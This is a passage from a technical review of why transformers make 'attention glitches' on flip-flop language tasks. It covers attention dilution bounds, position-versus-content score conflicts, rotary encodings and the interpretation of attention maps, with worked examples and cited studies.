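The main pattern of the 2023 study reappears here, with different code and a different network. Every design was perfect on ordinary strings, and these four all lost accuracy on sparse or dense strings. Results again varied between runs. For the encoding by distance, accuracy on dense strings averaged 41% with a spread of 47 points, so some runs got most of these strings right and others almost none. Four runs are too few to estimate an average reliably when single runs differ by that much.

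The table also shows that a network can be nearly perfect on one kind of rare string and fail badly on the other. The network without an explicit encoding made almost no errors on the sparse strings but got almost every dense string wrong, while the rotary network got every dense string right and failed on more than a quarter of the sparse ones. Testing on only one of the two sets would have missed a serious weakness in one of these networks.

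The per-string scores exaggerate the difference between sparse and dense strings. The networks with a learned vector for each position made errors in 9% of sparse strings and 73% of dense ones. If the errors are independent, these figures correspond to glitch rates of about 2.7% on sparse strings and 1.1% on dense strings, so a single read would be more likely to go wrong in a sparse string. These estimates are rough because they start from averages over four runs, and if errors cluster heavily in the dense strings, the glitch rate could be higher there instead. With independent errors, a glitch rate of about 5.5% would be enough to produce the 0.15% score of the network without an explicit encoding, so that score doesn't mean the network failed on almost every read.

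## Attention weight spread too thin over long sequences

Liu and colleagues point out that trained transformers answer most reads with long gaps correctly, but make errors on dense strings, where the last write is close by. These results do not fit the simplest explanation for the errors, that a transformer uses only the last n tokens and guesses when the last write is further back.

Transformers can use distant tokens but may not focus on them sharply enough. Softmax gives every visible token some weight, and as the number of tokens grows, less may remain for the one that matters. Liu and colleagues call this attention dilution.

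### The largest weight softmax can give

Suppose that every score a head computes lies between −s and s. A token gets the most weight when its own score is s and the other T − 1 tokens all score −s. No weight can therefore exceed

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+(T-1)\,e^{-s}} = \frac{1}{1+(T-1)\,e^{-2s}}$$

For s = 5, $e^{2s}$ is about 22,000. The cap is then about 0.977 for a sequence of 512 tokens and falls to one half near 22,000 tokens. It depends strongly on s:

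| Length T | s = 3 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.44 | 0.977 | above 0.9999 |
| 22,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | above 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.998 |

By Proposition 3 in the flip-flop paper, once T is of the order of $e^{2s}$, the largest attention weight stays below 1 by a fixed amount, whatever the input.

Solving the formula for s, which sets the score range, shows that s must be at least 5.4 at 512 tokens and 9.2 at a million to make a weight of 99% possible. The required scores grow only with the logarithm of the length, much more slowly than the T log T in the Proposition 2 construction.

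### What the bound assumes

Liu and colleagues assume that the vectors entering the head have length at most 1 and that the product of the query and key matrices has a bounded largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Every score therefore lies between minus and plus that singular value.

The limit on vector length matters a lot in practice. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, gives a vector of width 512 a length of about 22.6 before any learned rescaling. The product of two such lengths is 512, and a standard head of width 64 divides its scores by 8. With a largest singular value of 1, scores could range from −64 to 64, and s = 5 would need a singular value of only about 0.08. At 512 tokens, the bound therefore hardly restricts what a transformer of the canonical size could represent.

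It may still restrict what training produces. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) measured the spread of scores, the highest minus the lowest, in Google's Gemma 2B and 7B language models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over heads was 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model, whereas s = 5 allows a spread of 10. By the formula above, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give a single token at most 37% of the weight at 512 tokens and 7% at 4,000. Some heads had much wider spreads, up to 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger, and many heads may not need to pick out a single token.

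Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why the spread between attention scores stays moderate. Noise in the training labels discourages very large weights, and once softmax is sharp enough for the training data, the gradient that would push the other scores lower may vanish. The second reason fits the flip-flop experiments well, because the networks made almost no errors on ordinary strings and so had little left to learn from.

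### Thin attention can still give the right answer

Liu and colleagues note immediately after their proof that a small weight on the correct token does not by itself produce a wrong answer. A head outputs a weighted average of values, and the value matrix can map the ignored tokens to zero, so that only the writes contribute to the output.

In the pure version of the task, suppose the values are +1 for σ1, −1 for σ0 and 0 for ⊥. If a string has a single σ1 followed by 511 ⊥ inputs and the head spreads its weight evenly over all 512 tokens, the output is 1/512, or about 0.002. A read-out that checks the sign still gives the correct answer because the output is positive, and layer normalization can scale the signal back up. The Proposition 2 network lacks this protection because it represents a stored 0 by the number 0 and rounds the output at a fixed threshold.

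Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that under soft attention, with smooth functions in the rest of the network, changing one symbol in an input of length n moves the output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. If one symbol decides the answer, as in a flip-flop string with a single write, the network's confidence must shrink toward that of a coin flip as n grows, even if its answer is still correct. Hahn also proved that hard attention can't recognise parity, by fixing a small part of the input so that every head attends only to that part. That argument doesn't apply to the flip-flop, because fixing one write at the end of the string settles the answer.

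Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that a network can be right at any length in spite of this limit. Their language FIRST contains the bit strings that start with a 1, so it resembles a flip-flop string with one write at the beginning. They built a transformer whose output before the final sigmoid, the function that turns it into a probability, is

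$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+n-1}\left([w_1 = 1]-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where c is a constant, $w_1$ is the first bit and the bracket is 1 if that bit is a 1 and 0 otherwise. The fraction has the same form as the cap in Proposition 3, with c in place of 2s. The sign is always correct, and their implementation made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. But with c = 1 and n = 512, the network gives a correct "yes" a probability of only 50.07%.

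Chiang and Cholak proved that layer normalization can bring the loss as close to zero as desired, regardless of length, if it omits the small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. With the constant, the loss was lower than without normalization but still grew with length. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) makes a similar case for normalization after the attention step, using a task in which a small transformer must identify the tokens missing from its input.

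A correct sign can also be hard to learn. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on short FIRST strings could fail on longer ones. Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixed this and also helped a machine translation model handle longer sentences. A score of c then contributes $n^c$ to the softmax instead of $e^c$, so with c = 1 the first token keeps about half the weight at every length.

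### What dilution predicts for sparse and dense strings

The training and test strings in the 2023 flip-flop experiments all have 512 tokens, so the cap in Proposition 3 is the same for every test set. The sets differ in the mix of tokens that share the attention weight. A dense string averages 115 writes, more than four times the 26 in a training string. A sparse string has about 249 ignore instructions, compared with 203 in a training string, an increase of less than a quarter.

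If the value matrix discards ignored tokens, the other writes are the only competition. Suppose the latest write scores 3 points higher than each earlier write, and the earlier writes all score the same. Its weight is then $e^3$, or about 20 times that of any one of them. The answer is wrong only if the earlier writes of the opposite bit outnumber those of the same bit by more than 20. The written bits are random, so the chance of this follows from coin-flip arithmetic for a read at the end of the string:

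| Type of string | Writes | Chance that earlier writes outvote the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 3 or 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 26 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Dense | 115 | about 1 in 40 |

Such a network would almost certainly pass the ordinary test, and training would do little to widen the gap. On dense strings it would err regularly. The numbers are only illustrative, since real heads need not score all earlier writes equally, but they show how dilution could cause errors that appear only on dense strings. Liu and colleagues describe dilution only as a potential cause of the dense errors.

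Dilution explains the sparse errors much less well. With only three or four writes in a string, few earlier writes can draw attention away from the latest one. Ignored tokens could still interfere if the network fails to discard them completely, which is plausible in the written language because the same tokens `0` and `1` follow both writes and ignores. But sparse strings would have barely more of this interference than training strings. If every ignored bit leaked a small, equal amount into the output, the random total would be only about 11% larger.

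Opper and colleagues trained networks with rotary position encoding that failed on 27% of sparse strings, which corresponds to a glitch rate of roughly 9% if errors are independent. If equal leakage caused that rate, the networks should also have erred on 6 to 7% of ordinary reads, but they scored perfectly on ordinary strings. The cause must be something that differs more between the two kinds of string, and the distance to the last write is the obvious candidate.

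The networks without an explicit position encoding fit the dilution account much better, with almost no errors on sparse strings and almost no dense strings fully correct. Opper and colleagues offer a related explanation, that such networks may infer position from dilution itself, because the signal from an early "anchor" token weakens as more tokens share the attention weight. In a dense string, many possible anchors lie close together and confuse the count. They did not look inside the networks to confirm this, but it would explain why these networks did so much worse than the others on dense strings. The rotary networks got every dense string right, so more writes do not always cause errors.

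Liu and colleagues also tried changing the softmax temperature, which multiplies all scores by a constant. Glitches remained at every setting they tried, though a suitable multiplier should have removed them if thin attention were the only problem. Dilution may still contribute, because a larger multiplier also makes a head more confident when the wrong token has the highest score.

### How fast the scores must grow with length

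Veličković and colleagues extended the dilution argument from one head to whole transformers. They proved that attention scores stay within fixed bounds in any transformer with fixed network weights, continuous layers and a finite set of possible input vectors. Each attention weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows, so every head that attends to the whole input must eventually spread its attention out. The result doesn't apply to the Proposition 2 networks because their network weights grow with the input length.

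The paper also proves that a single head that must find the largest item will make errors once the number of items n exceeds $e^{\delta}/\epsilon$, where δ is the spread of scores and ε is the rounding precision of the computer's numbers. With a spread of 10 and 32-bit numbers, the threshold is about 180 billion items. Errors can start much earlier, but this theorem does not imply any at 512 tokens.

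Their experiment shows errors at far smaller sizes. They trained a one-head network on sets of 5 to 16 items to report the class of the largest item, with ten possible classes. Accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, which is close to chance. Dilution is probably not the only cause. The items have random sizes between 0 and 1, so the second-largest item tends to be closer to the largest in larger sets, and the head may give the wrong one the highest score. Sharpening the weights at test time raised accuracy on 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

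More recent theory explains why crowding near the top matters. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds that if the scores behave like independent draws from a bell curve, the top token takes all the weight once the multiplier on the scores grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$, while geometric models of the scores give a threshold of $\log n$. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds that the margin a relevant token needs over the rest also grows logarithmically. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold of $n^{2/(d-1)}$ for keys spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, so the threshold is proportional to $n$ when $d = 3$.

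Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, reconcile several such laws by counting how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. The multiplier must be larger when more competitors are close to the top score.

Designers of long-context models already scale scores this way. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, adjusts the softmax temperature to counter "attention fading". *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes document retrieval failures in inputs of around a million tokens to the same effect. One remedy it studies is to multiply the scores by a constant times log N, where N is the size of the collection.

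For the flip-flop, a logarithmic multiplier would be enough to separate writes from ignored tokens, because their content differs and a head can give them clearly different scores. Two writes of the same bit differ only in position, so the scores in the Proposition 2 network have to grow much faster.

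## Position outweighing content in the choice of the latest write

A head can also fail by giving its highest score to the wrong token. To answer a read, it has to ignore everything except the writes and choose the latest of them. Standard attention combines these two steps by giving each earlier token a single score, the sum of one part that depends on its content and another that depends on its position. A strong preference for recent tokens can let a recent no-op outscore an older write, while a weak one leaves two neighbouring writes almost tied.

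### How strong each preference must be

In the pure version of the task, suppose a write gets a bonus of b points over a no-op and every token loses r points for each step of distance. ALiBi, one of the position encodings that Liu and colleagues tried, subtracts this kind of penalty. A write d steps back scores b − rd. The no-op at the current position scores 0, so the write scores higher only if b is greater than rd.

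The bonus cancels out between two writes, so the later of two adjacent writes gets $e^r$ times the weight of the earlier one. For the latest write to outweigh all earlier writes together in every string, r must be at least ln 2, about 0.69. The bonus must then exceed 97 to cover a gap of 140 steps and 173 to cover a gap of 250. With a bonus of 30, covering a gap of 250 steps limits r to 0.12, which gives the later of two adjacent writes at most 13% more weight than the earlier one.

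Training on FFL(0.8) rarely tests a head on long gaps or on runs of conflicting writes. Gaps of 140 instructions or more almost never occur, so a head with b = 150r would make almost no mistakes in training but would still attend more to a no-op than to the latest write on the longer gaps in the sparse set. If r is 0.5, three writes of the opposite bit directly before the latest write can together receive more attention than it does, and that pattern is about 90 times as common in FFL(0.1) as in FFL(0.8). The same conflict between position and content could therefore cause errors on both sparse and dense strings. This is a simplified model of one head and doesn't show that trained networks fail in this way.

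Discarding the no-ops through the value matrix can make thin attention harmless, and in principle it would also avoid this conflict. But with r = 0.69 and no bonus, a write's weight halves with every step. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is $2^{-149}$, so the weight would round to zero after about 150 steps.

### Proposition 4

Liu and colleagues analyse the conflict in a one-layer, one-head network that does the pure task. The network uses a linear position encoding, so position t enters as the single number t/C, where C is a large constant. Their Proposition 4 gives a condition that the head must meet to choose the right token at every length.

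The score that position i gives to position j has four terms:

$$s_{i\to j} = A(x_i, x_j) + B(x_i)\,j + D(x_j)\,i + \gamma\, i j$$

| Term | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A | The types of both tokens |
| B · j | The type of the token at i and the position j |
| D · i | The type of the token at j and the position i |
| γ · i · j | The two positions only |

The number γ is the dot product of two vectors, divided by C². One vector is the part of the query matrix that multiplies the position number, and the other is the corresponding part of the key matrix. For a query at position i, moving a token one step closer changes its score by B + γi. If γ is not zero, the preference for recent tokens grows or shrinks as the sequence goes on.

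The proof uses two sequences of length T and looks at the scores from the last position:

- **One early write, then only no-ops.** The write at position 1 should win. Its score grows at most in proportion to T, but the score of the no-op at position T contains γT². If γ is positive, the no-op wins once T is large enough, so γ can't be positive.
- **An early write and a late write.** The write at position T − 1 should win over the one at position 1. Its score contains γT(T − 1), while the score of the early write again grows at most in proportion to T. If γ is negative, the early write wins once T is large enough, so γ can't be negative.

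A head that is right at every length must therefore have γ = 0, which means that the two position vectors are perpendicular.

A worked example shows how much a small deviation matters. Let the score be j + 2i for a write and j for a no-op. A write then scores more than 2i and a no-op at most i, so the latest write wins at every length, and γ is zero. Now add a term γij:

| γ | What happens |
|---|---|
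| 0 | The latest write wins at every length |
| 0.001 | After about 1,000 positions, the current no-op beats a single write at the start |
| −0.001 | After 1,000 positions, the earliest write beats the latest |

All three heads choose correctly on every string of 512 tokens. So Proposition 4 doesn't rule out a correct head, and it doesn't by itself explain errors on strings of the training length.

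Setting γ to zero is also not enough. Layer 2 of the Proposition 2 network has γ = 0 because its queries ignore position, but its bonus for flagged tokens offsets a difference of at most T positions. If the network is built for T = 512 and gets 1,024 tokens, a flagged bit at position 2 scores 1.004c, while an unflagged token at position 1,023 scores 1.998c and gets more attention.

Training is very unlikely to make γ exactly zero. Two random directions in the 64 dimensions of a canonical head have a typical cosine of about 0.125 in absolute value, and the probability that they are exactly perpendicular is zero. Training can shrink γ, but once the head is right on all training strings, shrinking it further barely lowers the loss. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, might help by removing position from the queries, though γ would still not normally reach zero.

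Liu and colleagues conclude that training may get stuck in spurious local optima, solutions that small changes can't improve although better ones exist, but they state that they did not try to prove this. Proposition 4 concerns which weights are correct and does not cover the path that training takes.

These errors also differ from those caused by dilution. In the sequence with one write and a positive γ, the no-op's lead grows with the square of the length, so the head ends up putting nearly all its weight on the wrong token. Hard attention would make the same mistake, and sharper attention would only shift more weight to the wrong token.

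### Attention that drifts on longer sequences

Liu and colleagues observed something similar in a trained network with one layer, one head and a linear position encoding. The network trained on sequences of 500 inputs, half of them writes on average. The test sequence of 834 inputs consisted of a write, 32 no-ops, a write of the other bit and 800 more no-ops.

Positions early in the sequence attended correctly to the latest write. Attention began to drift at later positions, and by the end of the sequence it was entirely on recent no-ops, which hold no information about the stored bit. (The paper calls these tokens reads, but the pure task has no read instruction.) A footnote puts the total weight "not on the most recent write" at about $10^{-7}$, which contradicts the main text unless "write" is a slip for "read". If it is a slip, the write's share of the output was about as small as the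 rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1, and the rest of the network could hardly have recovered the bit.

The team suggests the effect in Proposition 4 as a possible cause. A positive γ would produce this drift, but so would a fixed bonus for writes combined with a steady preference for recent tokens, as in the Proposition 2 network on strings that are too long. Measuring γ in the trained head would help distinguish the two explanations.

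The test also combined two conditions that were new to the network, positions beyond 500 and long gaps. When half of the inputs are writes, the chance that 32 given inputs are all no-ops is 1 in 4.3 billion, so the training data almost certainly contained no gap close to 800. A test on long gaps within the first 500 positions would show whether a long gap alone is enough to cause the errors.

### The general form of the conflict

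Opper and colleagues make the argument without assuming a linear encoding. They write the attention weights as

$$\text{softmax}(S + D)$$

where S holds the content scores, the scaled dot products of queries and keys, and D holds a learned bonus or penalty for each distance. They distinguish attention by position alone, attention by content alone and "content followed by position", such as choosing the most recent relevant item. In their view standard attention manages position or content alone but struggles to apply them in sequence, because S and D are independent of each other.

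A new distribution should hurt the distance bonus D more than the content score S, because a write is equally relevant at any distance but training fits the bonuses only to distances that occur often enough. In *Understanding Attention Glitches with Threshold Relative Attention*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues add that these learned bonuses can raise the weight of an irrelevant token even when its content score is very low.

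The proposed remedy removes the irrelevant tokens and then counts distance only among the rest. Its success supports the diagnosis, but because it makes both changes at once, it doesn't show how much the irrelevant tokens and the way distance is counted each contribute to the errors.

The team also compared attention maps with those of the Forgetting Transformer, which adds a learned recency preference to ordinary content scores. In a two-layer network with one head per layer, training had weakened the recency preference so that attention focused on the writes, and the network failed to generalise. The simple model above predicts this when the content bonus is limited. However, the Proposition 2 construction adds the two scores and still works at any fixed length, so the claim that favouring one part "must come at the expense of the other" is too strong.

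### What rotary encodings learn about position

A rotary encoding splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. This makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens without a separate matrix D. The fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, studied how Google's Gemma 7B uses these pairs. Some heads rely mostly on the fastest pairs and attend to a fixed relative position, such as the current token or the one before it, whatever token is there. A head can attend to the previous token by making all keys identical and turning the query by one step beforehand, so that it lines up only with the previous token's key. Most of the length of the query and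 key vectors is in the slow pairs, which the team believes carry content. Over 512 tokens the slowest pair turns by only 0.05 radians, which lowers the score of a matching query and key by about 0.1%.

Opper and colleagues summarise this as learning either fully positional or fully semantic attention, but the original findings are less absolute. Barbero and colleagues also describe a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start-of-text token. This head combines content and position, but only at a distance of one token, whereas the latest write can be hundreds of tokens back.

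This longer search is difficult with either fast or slow pairs. The fastest pair separates neighbouring tokens well, but it has nearly completed a full turn after 6 tokens, so a matching score is back at 96% of its maximum. A pair slow enough to make less than half a turn in 512 tokens changes the score between neighbouring tokens by at most 0.6% of its maximum. A head can combine several pairs or use large vectors, so these limits don't prove that the search must fail. The rotation also doesn't automatically favour recent tokens, as many had assumed it did. Barbero and colleagues prove that for random queries and keys the average score is zero at every distance.

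This may explain why the rotary networks of Opper and colleagues failed on sparse strings but not on dense ones, since fast pairs would help much more with nearby writes than with distant ones. They say only that these networks seem to learn a strategy fitted to the training distribution.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define the distinction between positional and symbolic attention exactly. On a given input, a head is positional if its scores stay the same when the earlier tokens swap places, and symbolic if each score moves with its token. They prove that a head can be both only if it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. The ideal flip-flop head is neither, because its attention should stay at the later place when two writes swap, but move with the latest write when that write swaps with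 a later no-op. The theorem allows such mixed heads, so it doesn't show that the task is impossible.

The same team found that in the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 model families, symbolic heads tend to use slow pairs and positional heads tend to use moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs were associated with nearly even attention, which differs somewhat from the account of Gemma 7B.

Content-based attention also generalises better to longer inputs. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer rotary transformers with one head per layer on two tasks with the same structure. In one, the network follows numbers that give how many steps to jump back, and in the other it follows matching letters. The networks solved the letter task on much longer inputs than the number task. This agrees with the view that S generalises better than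 D, but each letter led to a single place, so the networks never had to choose the latest of several matches.

### More layers and other encodings

Proposition 4 covers one head in one layer with a linear encoding, while the canonical baseline has 6 layers of 8 heads. Several layers together could reach further back than one. If a head can find the last write only within 150 steps, it can still store the bit at every position in that range. The next layer can copy the bit from any of these positions, which extends the reach to 300 steps. Six layers would reach 900 steps, more than a 512-token string needs. No published result shows that trained networks do this.

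Transformers with several layers seem to have trouble choosing the latest item, and the causal mask may explain why. When a network processes a write, it can check whether another write came before it, but not whether another will follow. It can therefore label the first write and later find it by that label alone. It can't label the latest write this way, so it has to compare positions when it reaches the read.

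Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this difference in *Born a Transformer*. Their tasks ask for the token that followed the first or the last occurrence of a given symbol, and they call the last-occurrence version conceptually equivalent to the flip-flop task. Programs in C-RASP[pos], a small language that mimics transformer computations, can find the first occurrence but not the last.

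*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) links these programs to trained transformers with any number of layers and absolute position encodings. The programs can use position only to look at a fixed neighbourhood or to follow a repeating pattern, such as every second token. If a program exists for a task, an idealised training procedure that favours simple solutions and fits all inputs up to half the maximum length eventually gets the longer ones right too. The paper proves that no such program exists for a simple flip-flop language. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover that language, but according to the paper, its main theorem doesn't rule out generalisation on tasks that have no such program.

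Experiments by Opper and colleagues agree with the predicted difference. They trained small networks to find the symbol next to the first or last occurrence of a trigger, on sequences of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on 51 to 500. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over four runs when the answer was the symbol after the trigger:

| Position encoding | First occurrence | Last occurrence |
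|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| Learned per position | 70.8 | 11.8 |
| Learned per distance | 95.8 | 25.2 |
| Rotary | 99.3 | 38.1 |

Every encoding did much better on the first occurrence than on the last, including the rotary one, which the 2024 theory doesn't formally cover. Veitsman and colleagues report that the theory's conclusions still match the behaviour of rotary networks in their experiments. Large pretrained models are a partial exception. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models had trouble finding the first occurrence as well as the last, even in strings of at most 50 characters.

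## What the attention heads of trained networks do

Proposition 4 gives a condition that a correct head must meet, but it doesn't show what heads learn in practice. To find out, Liu and colleagues looked at attention maps, which list the weight that each position gives to itself and to every earlier position. They trained networks on the pure version of the task, in which the ideal head always attends to the latest write. On a sequence that the team used for several of its maps, it would behave as follows:

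| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | σ1 | ⊥ | σ0 | ⊥ | ⊥ | σ0 | σ1 | ⊥ |
| Correct state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Position that gets all the weight | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

### One layer with one head

The smallest networks had one layer and one head. The team trained some of them with attention sharpening, an extra term in the training loss that rewards a head for putting its weight on few tokens. One version of the term is the entropy of the weights,

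$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

which is 0 if one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln T, if T tokens share it equally. Other versions reward a large maximum weight or a large Euclidean norm of the weights.

Networks with and without attention sharpening both gave correct answers. The sharpened head put all its weight on the latest write, while the ordinary head's attention map was much less clean. The task loss alone does little to clean up the map, because the answer is right as soon as the latest write outweighs the competing ones. In a comparison with eight networks per setting, sharpening also seemed to limit the size of the weight matrices. This is a little surprising, since the simplest way to widen the gaps between scores is to enlarge the query and key matrices.

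### Six layers with eight heads each

A network of the canonical size has 48 attention heads, though the pure task needs only one. Without sharpening, the heads spread their attention weight in complicated patterns that were hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues conclude that networks with more layers and heads than necessary learn the flip-flop task through soft attention.

With sharpening, the attention patterns were simpler, and one head in the first layer matched the ideal map exactly. Applying the entropy term to only the first layer had the same effect. The later layers of that network also attended sharply, although the term did not cover them.

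The matching head is suggestive, but its attention pattern doesn't show that the network relies on it. Switching the head off and counting the errors would test this more directly. The sequence is also easy, because the latest write is never more than two positions back. A head that failed on every longer gap would produce the same attention map.

### Heads that settle on an early write

Sharpening lowers the glitch rate but doesn't eliminate glitches, and it can introduce a new kind of error. Some sharpened one-layer heads put their attention weight on a write near the start of the sequence, even after later writes have replaced the bit. Liu and colleagues call this a bad local minimum and saw it with different kinds of sharpening loss.

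The arithmetic of softmax, which they don't discuss in this context, helps to explain why such a head stays stuck. If each token's value is a single number $v_j$ and the head's output is $o$, a small change in the score $z_j$ changes the output at the rate

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_j} = \alpha_j\,(v_j - o)$$

Suppose σ1 has value +1 and σ0 has value −1, and the head puts nearly all its weight on an early σ0 although the latest write is a σ1. The output is then close to −1. If the latest write has a weight of $10^{-8}$, raising its score changes the output at a rate of only about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Lowering the early write's score also has almost no effect, because its value is almost equal to the output. Both scores therefore get almost no training signal, and the sharpening term is already close to its best value.

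This doesn't explain why the head came to attend to an early write. Liu and colleagues suggest that the causal mask is responsible, though they say they don't have a full explanation. In a sequence of 500 inputs, all 500 positions can attend to the first input, but only the last position can attend to the last one. A head can also give the right output by attending to any write that stored the current bit, not just the latest. Early writes therefore have more chances to be useful during training.

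The problem was much more likely when half of the training inputs were no-ops than when 90% were. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't give, is that a σ1 input determines the state at its own position, so a head there can attend to any earlier σ1 and still be right, however many σ0 inputs lie in between. A one-layer head can't safely do this at a no-op. Writes make up half of the positions when half of the inputs are no-ops, but only a tenth when 90% are. Training with a loss that counts only the answers at no-ops would show whether this matters.

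Jerad and colleagues suggest that position encodings such as ALiBi, which favour recent tokens, may work well partly because they approximate hard attention that breaks ties in favour of the rightmost token. Favouring recent tokens would also counteract a bias toward early writes.

### Why an attention map can mislead

Some unsharpened networks gave the right answer while putting their largest weight on the wrong token. This is possible because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector before adding up the results. In this invented example, the latest write is σ1 and the values are single numbers:

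| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ0, an older write | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| σ1, the latest write | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| ⊥, the current input | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The no-op has twice the weight of the latest write, but the total is positive (0.23), which gives the correct state of 1. When Liu and colleagues compared the lengths of the weighted value vectors instead of the weights, the correct token ranked first. The weighted values are therefore a better guide than the weights to what a head passes on, although later layers can still change or discard it.

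A weight near zero is more informative. In a network with one layer and one head, a token's content can reach the output at another position only through the attention weight on that token. If the weight is about $10^{-8}$, which the team counts as zero, the token contributes practically nothing. This applies only to the token actually at that position, because if a σ0 replaced a no-op after the latest write, a correct head would move all its weight to the σ0.

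In deeper networks, a zero attention weight doesn't rule out dependence, because an earlier layer can copy the bit to an intermediate position, where a later layer can read it.

In large language models too, a token can receive a large attention weight and contribute little to the output. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes "attention sinks", initial tokens that receive very large weights, and attributes them to numerical stability. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that 60% of the attention weight went to sinks across all 1,024 heads of the language model Mistral-7B, measured on passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. On an attention map, a flip-flop head stuck on an early write looks much like a sink. A sink can be harmless if its value vector contributes little, but an early write carries a bit that may be wrong.

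Heads can attend to the same token and have opposite effects. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) studied how a language model chooses between a fact it has learned and a contradictory statement in its prompt. Several heads strongly promoted the answer in the prompt, and two strongly promoted the learned fact. All of these heads attended mainly to the word in the prompt that contradicted the fact, so their attention maps would not show which answer each head promoted.

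### Many solutions to the same task

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the algorithm its parts carry out. Flip-flop networks are a difficult case for this approach because most trained heads don't resemble the correct algorithm, even though it is known and very simple. Liu and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, spurious solutions and training dynamics that are hard to understand. They cite similar findings in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author with their paper.

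Wen and colleagues studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types. To predict a closing bracket, a network needs the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. The textbook solution is to attend only to that bracket, much like the lookup in the flip-flop language.

The team trained networks with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. Every network predicted at least 97% of the final closing brackets correctly, but most didn't learn the textbook attention pattern. The team also trained 40 networks from different initial weights and compared their attention maps on one string of 16 brackets by summing the squared differences. The average difference between two networks was 2.20 with a linear position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for random maps.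 It fell to 0.24 when the team fixed the first layer's output to contain only each bracket's type and nesting depth.

Even uniform attention can solve the task. Once the first layer has supplied each bracket's type and depth, an opening bracket can add a vector to the sum and its matching closing bracket can add the opposite vector. Every closed pair cancels out, leaving only the brackets that are still open. The feed-forward network then reads off the deepest one. Networks with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy in the team's experiments.

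Flip-flops allow less freedom than brackets, because a write replaces the old bit without cancelling its contribution to the average. One layer of uniform attention can't distinguish σ0 σ1 ⊥ from σ1 σ0 ⊥, which have the same average but opposite answers. Uniform attention could work if each write carried a mark for whether it changed the bit, but producing that mark requires knowing the previous bit, which is the flip-flop problem. The numbers for brackets therefore don't show how much flip-flop solutions vary.

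An attention map can also be easy to read but irrelevant to how the network does its task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy its input, and its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. The network was more than 90% accurate, probably because the residual connection, which adds each position's input to the layer's output, can copy the input without attention.

Whether readable heads matter may depend on how one tests them. Wen and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of language models that seem to disagree. In one, researchers switched off single heads and left the rest unchanged, and the most important heads tended not to be readable. In the other, researchers removed heads gradually while the rest adapted, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions. The importance of the ideal-looking head in the sharpened flip-flop network could also depend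 on the test.

Wen and colleagues stress that it may still be possible to explain a particular network by tracing how its parts work together. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, did this for three networks trained to follow a chain of three links between symbols. Each network had 12 layers with one head per layer. Muşat traced which heads passed on the information, then checked the result by removing heads. In all three networks, the first useful head connected the two symbols of each pair, but the rest of the circuit differed. Each network used four heads, although three would have been enough, and most of the other heads did nothing useful.

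So redundancy and variation don't prevent a circuit-level explanation, but an explanation of one network may not apply to another. Muşat's task also differs from the flip-flop in that the network never has to choose the latest of several matching symbols.

### Which part learns first

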